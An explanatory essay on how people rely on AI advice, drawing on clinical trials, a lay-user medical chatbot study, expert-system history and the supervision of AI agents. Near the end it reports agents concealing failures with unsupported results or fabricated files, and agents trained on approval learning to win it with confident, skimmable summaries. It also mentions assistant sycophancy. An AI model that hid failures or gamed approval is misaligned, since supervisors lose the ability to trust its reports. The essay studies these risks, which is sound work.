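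Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine newer experiments that involved only generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. Results varied widely between experiments, and the agents may have misread some papers, but the overall pattern matches the 2024 analysis even though the two analyses share few studies.

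### Losing right answers

Chanda and colleagues published enough detail to estimate the terms in the formula. Their assistant was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The dermatologists' final answers were right in 577 of those 644, so a was about 0.90. When the assistant was wrong, their final answers were right in 31 of 92 decisions, so (1 − w)r was about 0.34. These values are close to those in the worked example and give a crossover of about 76%. If the dermatologists behaved the same way with other models, they would be more accurate than a model that was right 70% of the time but less accurate than one that was right 90% of the time.

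When doctors in the kidney trial misjudged GPT-5's advice, they nearly always did so by rejecting a correct suggestion. Doctors corrected only 85 of the 178 cases that they had initially got wrong and GPT-5 got right. Of the 69 cases they had initially got right, they changed only one to a wrong diagnosis after a wrong suggestion. Specialists in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) similarly corrected only 35% to 47% of their initial mistakes after seeing AI advice.

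Doctors in the kidney trial may also have used the AI passively. Before they saw any suggestion, doctors in the AI group were right in only 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. The AI group may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming, although the gap could have other causes.

A study of 227 radiologists found the same reluctance with an image-reading system. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, described the results at a conference covered in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI beat 78% of the radiologists on one standard measure of accuracy, but seeing its output did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight.

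Builders of expert systems worried that users would accept a program's mistakes. That can still happen, but in these trials, ignoring a model's correct answers hurt doctors' results more than accepting its wrong ones. Warning such users to be more sceptical would probably make their results worse.

### What the person can add

Whether to defer to a model depends on more than its accuracy, as two tasks in the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues show. In both, an AI was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

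*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers another explanation, based on how much the person's information overlaps with the model's. A technician who suspects the relay because the motor is dead may feel more certain when a model also identifies the relay as the fault. But if the model based its diagnosis on the dead motor too, the technician is counting one piece of evidence twice. The technician adds more by telling the model about the empty tank.

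This suggests dividing the work instead of having a person check everything. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may also have differed in other ways. Rajpurkar proposes having the AI read the cases where its confidence is high and leaving the rest to doctors, who would see its advice only when they were unsure.

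Suppose a model is right 95% of the time overall. It is confident in 90% of cases and right in 98% of those, and it is right in 68% of the rest. If the user in the worked example reviews only the uncertain cases, accuracy rises to about 95.3%, compared with 87% if the same user reviews everything. Almost all of that benefit comes from accepting the confident answers without review. It also depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy.

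People may contribute more when writing than when choosing between fixed answers. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, raters preferred explanations of end-of-life care that doctors had revised from an AI draft over those written by a doctor or an AI alone. On a five-point scale, the revised drafts scored 1.1 points higher than doctors' own explanations for empathy and 0.3 points higher for medical validity. It is unclear from the study which part of the process produced these gains.

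### Rare errors that cost more

Accuracy counts every mistake equally. A model that is right 95% of the time could still be a poor choice if its few errors are disastrous and the mistakes people introduce are mild, such as an unnecessary blood test. Research on medical models rarely measures how severe the errors are. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, more than 95% of which used accuracy as the main measure.

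In the worked example with the 95% model, the user fixes 15 answers in every 1,000 and spoils 95. Checking is therefore worthwhile if an error the user fixes would have done more than about 6.3 times as much harm as one the user introduces. A missed heart attack easily does that much more harm than an unnecessary blood test.

Even when some of a model's errors are serious, relying on people instead helps only if they can catch those errors and find the right answer, and they may find the same cases difficult. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested 228 doctors on complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers chose these cases because their model gave good advice overall but did worse on complex ones. Without its advice, the doctors chose the best treatment only 47.1% of the time. A hospital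 that gives its hardest cases to people needs evidence that they do better on them than the model does.

### Written cases and real patients

Most of the trials in the table used written cases, in which someone had already collected the facts and left out irrelevant details. For this reason, Goh and colleagues warned against using their results to justify diagnosis without a doctor. A written case also gives the doctor and the model the same information, which removes much of what a doctor could add. In a clinic, the doctor may notice that a patient is short of breath or seems afraid to answer a question.

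Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies in which language models beat people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Such evidence goes out of date quickly. Emanuel and his co-authors dismissed another review because 80 of its 83 studies used older versions of ChatGPT, but epocrates notes that newer models have also replaced the ones in Emanuel and his co-authors' own evidence.

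Robert Wachter, a doctor and author of a book on AI in medicine, agrees that a model given well-prepared facts will often outperform doctors, and that doctors may hinder it. But he objected that patients don't know which facts matter, citing an Oxford study in which models diagnosed far less accurately when laypeople described the case than when the models received the full written version. Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler replied in Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, that the laypeople were describing someone else's illness. A participant who read that a patient had the worst headache of their life might type only "bad headache", which a real sufferer would be less likely to do.

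They also cited a study of 461 real visits in which an AI questioned patients online and recommended treatment. Doctors then saw the patients and could read the AI's recommendations, but their own recommendations were worse. This is much better evidence against the objection than another set of written cases. However, the study measured the quality of recommendations, and the later trial in Nairobi showed that better decisions do not always lead to healthier patients.

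A model may also look better on a written test than in a clinic because the test doesn't measure cost. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes earlier research in which models recommended more tests and referrals than doctors did, and doctors' plans for real outpatients were more practical and cost-effective. In the study's own experiment, nine primary care doctors followed guidelines 50.5% of the time when working alone and 70.0% after seeing AI recommendations. They deferred to the AI more in specialist cases than in familiar clinic cases, where they more often left their plans unchanged.

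The objection is strongest when the doctor supplies information the model would otherwise lack. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen doctors interviewed simulated patients by voice while an assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. The right diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. If a doctor failed to ask about a symptom, the assistant probably never received that information. A system that questions patients well by itself would remove much of the doctor's advantage.

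### Who answers for the decision

Professional bodies often defend human control on grounds other than accuracy. John Whyte, who leads the American Medical Association, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that doctors "have to be in the loop" because healthcare is delivered to people. This is a reason to have a doctor present, but not a way to decide when the doctor should overrule a model.

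Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two doctors who took part in the GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues, accept that models may become better at diagnosis, but argue that choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should take. In UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they say that "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine". For example, an elderly patient might reasonably refuse an operation that the guidelines recommend. They also say that someone must be accountable for deviating.

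Parsons and Rodman's argument works for decisions that depend on what a patient wants. It is much weaker for questions of fact, such as whether a lump is cancerous, because a doctor's willingness to take responsibility doesn't make a diagnosis more accurate. They also say that clinicians truly own a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in its outcome, which is a condition many workplaces will struggle to meet. A doctor who approves 60 recommendations an hour may carry the legal blame but does not meet it.

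In 1985, Woods described the double bind of being blamed without having real control. The legal scholar Michelle Mello raised a modern version with Wachter, who recounts it in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026). A model is right 20 times in a row, the doctor learns to trust it, and then it makes a mistake and the patient sues the doctor. This is hard to avoid under current rules, because regulation and liability are generally based on the assumption that a human is supervising.

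### Watching for an error that seldom comes

Mello's example also raises the practical problem that users of a very accurate model get little practice at spotting its errors and may stop looking for them. A model that is right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of being right 20 times in a row, and one that is right 99% of the time has about an 82% chance.

If users stop checking a strong model's answers, they accept all of them, and the user and model together are exactly as accurate as the model alone. This is a good reason to doubt that a human check makes the model safer, but it is not a reason to prefer the pair to the model. An organisation that counts on the check may neglect other precautions, such as testing the model on unusual cases or making mistakes easy to reverse.

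The lung-tissue trial described earlier suggests that people don't always stop checking. A hospital could find out whether its own staff still check by occasionally inserting a known error into a recommendation they review before it reaches a patient, and counting how often they catch it. It would also need to count how often they reject correct advice.

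## What do open conversation and everyday use change?

In most of the trials described so far, people received a well-defined case and a machine's answer to it. People who use a language-model assistant at home or at work usually start with neither. They decide what to ask, how to describe the problem and whether to act on the reply, and some now hand over a whole task instead of asking for advice. The expert-system studies covered few of these conditions.

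### The adviser that the critics wanted

Critics of expert systems wanted advice to emerge from a conversation that both sides could steer, and they studied people to learn how such conversations work. Karsenty and Brezillon (1995), in *Cooperative problem solving and explanation*, analysed dialogues between people because few cooperative programs existed. One study they cite recorded an experienced network designer talking with several less experienced ones. The less experienced designers seldom asked for a solution and usually proposed part of one, which the expert then assessed. When the expert disapproved of a proposal, he or she always gave a reason and often suggested an alternative.

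Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, set out what a program would need for open conversation. A typical program of the time displayed a question and waited indefinitely for the answer, and the user could not interrupt. Gilbert wanted both the program and the user to be able to ask questions, answer them, make statements and repair misunderstandings. In ordinary talk, a puzzled listener says "What?" and the speaker rephrases. Because repair takes so little effort, speakers can presume that the listener already knows whatever is needed and wait to be corrected.

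A language-model assistant meets most of this specification. The technician with the dead pump can propose a diagnosis, ask what is wrong with that diagnosis, and object to the reply. If the main fault of expert systems was that the machine controlled the questions, people should do well with an assistant that lets them direct the conversation.

The old research also gives a reason for doubt. Alty and Coombs studied university computer advisers in 1980 and found that in successful meetings, the adviser and the person seeking help shared control. But according to Woods, the person seeking help in those meetings was a partial expert, an experienced computer user with a task of their own, and the adviser was a specialist in the local system. Each had to step outside their own field to help define the problem.

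A chat window lets users share control of the conversation, but it does not give them the knowledge to direct it well. Karsenty and Brezillon note that people seeking advice often ask the wrong question because they do not know what information they need. Human experts compensate by working out what the person is trying to do. A technician who mentions the empty tank already has some expertise, but a homeowner who types "my pump is dead, is it the motor?" steers the conversation toward the wrong cause.

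### Ten medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people without that knowledge lead the conversation. This is the Oxford study that Robert Wachter cited against the case for autonomous AI doctors.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone at home with symptoms whose causes ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each scenario also included irrelevant details, as a real situation would.

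The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants worked through up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they considered relevant. Each group supplied 600 responses.

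The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| At least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned by the model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the participant's final answer | 34.5% at most | 34.5% at most | 34.5% at most |

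People who used a search engine instead of an assistant had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, even though the models alone could nearly always name one. The four groups did not differ reliably in choosing a course of action. About 43% of all their choices were right, while the models alone averaged 56.3%.

Performance was on average about 26 percentage points lower in conversation than with the written scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out information the model needed. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. Some participants also asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model was likely to say.

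The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One reply recommended emergency care, and the other recommended lying down in a dark room. Karsenty and Brezillon reported a similar problem with an expert system for repairing equipment. Technicians described the same fault differently, and some of their descriptions misled the program. Free conversation has not removed this problem, because a model's advice still depends on how the user describes the case.

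At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Choosing at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants did little better than chance at picking out the relevant ones.

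The scoring makes this second loss look worse than it was. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was relevant, with no penalty for wrong ones. A participant who copied every condition the assistant mentioned would have scored about 69% without understanding any of it. Still, participants were asked for all relevant conditions, and most left out suggestions that would have helped them.

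Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that these participants were describing someone else's illness. That could explain much of the first loss, but it explains the second less well because participants could reread both the scenario and the assistant's suggestions before answering. The models' age is a more serious limitation, since the data come from August to October 2024 and a current model may ask more questions and rank its suggestions more clearly. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would score higher on medical tests but leave open whether people using them would do better.

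### Who should ask the questions?

The results suggest that having the program direct the conversation had an advantage its critics overlooked. MYCIN's many questions were tedious, but they kept doctors from forgetting to mention the facts they covered. In open conversation, users choose what to mention and may leave out something important.

Gilbert's repair mechanism does not catch this kind of error because it works only when the user or the model detects a problem. A user can object if a model recommends a phone number from the wrong country, and some of Bean's participants did steer the conversation away from mistakes. But if a user leaves out a stiff neck and the model gives sensible advice for an ordinary headache, neither is likely to detect a problem.

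Doctors avoid this by interviewing patients, and an assistant can do the same. In the 461 clinic visits described earlier, an AI questioned patients online before making its recommendations, which were better than the doctors'. This supports having the AI ask questions, although nobody compared it with the same AI waiting for patients to volunteer their symptoms. To come closest to Alty and Coombs's successful meetings, an assistant would let users first describe the problem in their own words, then ask about whatever is missing and check that it has understood.

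Partial experts may need less help, because a nurse describing a patient or a mechanic describing an engine knows which details matter and can recognise the right suggestion in a list. The 1980 findings therefore predict that open conversation should help knowledgeable users more than lay users. Bean's experiment is consistent with this prediction for lay users but could not test it for knowledgeable ones, because it had no group of clinicians.

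The researchers also checked whether tests without real users could predict users' results. They first scored the models on 236 exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated patients, played by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants did. Across scenarios, their results were unrelated to the real participants' results on naming conditions and only weakly related on choosing what to do.

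Detailed knowledge of a model is therefore not enough to predict how well people will do with it. Benchmarks test the model without users, while expert-system studies involve real users but a different kind of system. Benchmarks are not obviously the better guide to where a person working with a model will fail, though neither method can replace testing the model with its actual users.

### From reluctant users to willing ones

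Builders of expert systems had trouble getting people to use them. Woods traced their worry about user acceptance to their idea of a consultant as someone called in to solve a problem that is too hard for the person who has it. On that view, designers have to build a good problem-solver and then persuade people to use it. Woods quoted two builders of medical programs who warned that "excellent decision making performance does not guarantee user acceptance". They proposed, among other things, putting useful office functions, such as data-entry forms and standard reports, into the same program as the adviser.

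People often had good reason not to use an expert system. According to Karsenty and Brezillon, its questions could seem incoherent to people who reasoned differently, so they had to make sense of the system as well as solve the problem. This added to the work the system was meant to reduce. The system also tended to fail on rare and difficult cases, where competent people most wanted help.

Many people now consult language-model assistants without anyone having to persuade them. Bean and colleagues cite survey evidence that one in six American adults consults a chatbot about health at least once a month.

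The old worry about acceptance was that people would decline to consult the machine, or would consult it and then not adopt its answer. Voluntary use addresses only the first problem. The second can occur even when people don't refuse to use a computer. The kidney specialists who saw GPT-5's suggestions often kept their own wrong diagnoses, and Bean's participants left out relevant conditions that the assistant had just mentioned.

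### What people use an assistant for

Staff in the expert-system studies used the systems to find a fault or treat a patient. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tools*, interviewed seven people who use language models for a much wider range of tasks. The researchers chose them from 78 survey respondents because they used the models for at least 13 of 22 everyday tasks from work and private life. Six checked with an assistant before speaking in a class or meeting, to make sure their comment would not sound out of place. Five asked it about conflicts or relationships.

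Two users turned to the assistant when they were tempted to buy something on impulse. One knew the purchase was unwise and wanted to hear someone else say so. The other wanted permission, and chose the assistant over friends because it tends to tell people what they want to hear. In the earlier experiments, sycophancy misled people who were looking for the truth, but this user had noticed it and was using it on purpose.

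The two rates that describe reliance do not fit such cases well. Advice to buy a pair of headphones is not right or wrong in the way that advice to replace a relay is, and the user may have decided before asking. Even when an answer can be wrong, the user may choose to accept it. One doctoral student ranked tasks by importance and gave course assignments and administration to a language model with little checking, accepting poorer results to save effort for research. An experimenter who counted accepted errors would record heavy over-reliance, even though the student made this trade-off deliberately.

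Kim, Choe and colleagues conclude that acceptance rates miss the more worrying behaviour of adopting the assistant's reasoning without exploring any other. One interviewee feared being confined to the options the assistant listed, which matches the prediction drawn from Woods's 1985 essay that a machine's own solution narrows the alternatives people consider. Interviews with seven people, selected because they use assistants heavily, can show that these kinds of use exist but not how common they are.

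### What choice and habit do to the predictions

A trial usually gives each participant the same number of cases. Outside the trial, some people ask an assistant nine questions a day and others ask one, which can change how much wrong advice people accept overall. If there are equally many light and heavy users, and the assistant is wrong equally often for both, the heavy users receive 90% of the wrong advice.

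| | Questions a day | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Light users | 1 | 30% |
| Heavy users | 9 | 70% |
| Average in a trial | Same for everyone | 50% |
| Average in everyday use | 10 between one of each | 66% |

The trial would understate everyday over-reliance because the people who accept the most errors also ask the most questions. A trial could equally overstate it if heavy users had learned where the assistant fails. If they accepted only 30% of its wrong advice and light users accepted 70%, the everyday figure would be 34%.

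It is unclear whether trials with planted errors understate or overstate the harm that wrong advice does in everyday use. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, wrong advice did more harm to people who said they trusted AI, and those people probably use it more. But people also choose which questions to bring to an assistant. Someone who uses one only for tasks it does well, or where mistakes are harmless, will suffer less than these trials suggest. The older expert-system studies avoided this difficulty because a technician whose employer supplies a program uses it on whatever breaks.

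Reliance also depends on habit, which an experiment of an hour or two cannot capture. Regular users get more chances to discover an assistant's weaknesses, but only where its mistakes become apparent. A student gets a mark on an assignment, but someone who follows advice about a quarrel never learns how the other approach would have gone. Knowing the risks may not change the habit. Some of the heavy users worried that their creativity or problem-solving would decline but planned to use assistants as much as before or more. One of them had developed a different habit of having the assistant ask him questions that made him think before he started a task.

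### When the user hands over the task

The interviewees who handed over whole assignments were already close to delegation, which agents take further. In *Interfacing the Expert*, Potter listed three ways a user and an expert system could depend on each other: advisory, cooperative and autonomous. The user studies dealt mainly with the advisory kind. An open conversation can be advisory or cooperative, depending on what the user does with it, and an agent carrying out a long task is largely autonomous.

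Suppose a building manager tells an agent to get the pump working again. The agent reads the maintenance log, concludes that the relay is faulty, orders a new one and books a fitter. The manager sees a short report at the end. The diagnosis, which a technician could once have rejected, is now one of many steps, and the manager may never learn that the agent made it. Delegation also removes the technician who had to take readings for the old program and might have noticed the empty tank.

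Reliance also becomes harder to measure. Suppose the agent takes 40 steps and gets one wrong, with each step equally likely to be the wrong one. It asks for approval at four steps, and the manager rejects a wrong step half the time when asked. The manager stops the mistake in only 4/40 × 0.5 = 5% of tasks. An experimenter who studied only the approval requests would report that the manager accepts 50% of errors, although 95% of errors go through.

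Asking for approval at every step may not help much, because of what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". If 40 requests cut the manager's chance of noticing the bad step from 50% to 10%, the manager would stop 10% of mistakes. If the agent asked only four times, at steps where half of all mistakes occur, and the manager's chance of noticing stayed at 50%, the manager would stop 25%. For agents, which steps require approval may matter as much as how carefully the user reads the requests.

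### Operators, pilots and agent users

Studies of people who supervise automated plants and aircraft seem a closer match for this manager than studies of people who consult an expert system. The manager watches or waits while something else does the work, and must step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues trace one meaning of "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person is there to prevent harm. They apply two ideas from automation research to agents: situation awareness, which means noticing and understanding what is going on, and the loss of performance when a person moves from doing a job to receiving information about it.

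Bainbridge's account of plant operators explains why this loss is likely. Like those operators, an agent's user gets little practice at the work before having to take over. Research on advice is less useful for explaining it, because a technician who takes every reading for a program at least knows the state of the equipment.

Supervising an agent still differs from supervising a plant. A plant operator works with one process for years, whereas an agent may plan a trip and edit a database on the same day. The operator can also read a pressure gauge that is independent of the controller, but an agent's user often relies on the agent's own report. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by giving unsupported results or fabricating files. Finally, the operator's job is to watch, while the agent's user wants the task finished and so has a reason to approve whatever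 finishes it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations assign approval to someone who does not benefit from the result.

The expert-system studies remain useful when an agent presents something to accept or reject, usually a plan at the start and a result at the end. In a study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. A plan that appears before the user has thought about the task may also shape how the user sees the task, as an early suggestion did for some of the airline pilots.

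People successfully delegate to other people without watching every step. A homeowner who hires a plumber, for example, checks that the water runs and complains if it doesn't. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that users will adapt to agents in a similar way, as they learned to judge search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The plumber example suggests that delegating without supervision is reasonable when the result is easy to check and a mistake is easy to undo. An agent that drafts a timetable meets both conditions, but one that can delete records or move money often doesn't, and checking its output afterwards may be too late.

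Where supervision is necessary, Mitchell and colleagues propose measures from both traditions. Some resemble good practice in a control room, such as limiting what the agent may do without permission, rotating the people who watch it, and having them regularly do the work themselves. Others resemble critiquing, such as having people record their own decision before they see the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and have not tested whether these measures work together. Some of the measures also conflict with the reason for using an agent, because a person who must work out every decision first saves little time.

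Neither tradition had to consider a machine that learns from its supervisor. An expert system's rules stayed the same however carelessly a technician followed them. Companies that build agents may treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train on it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that tired users would then reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Later versions would get better at winning approval, and users would have even less reason to look closely.
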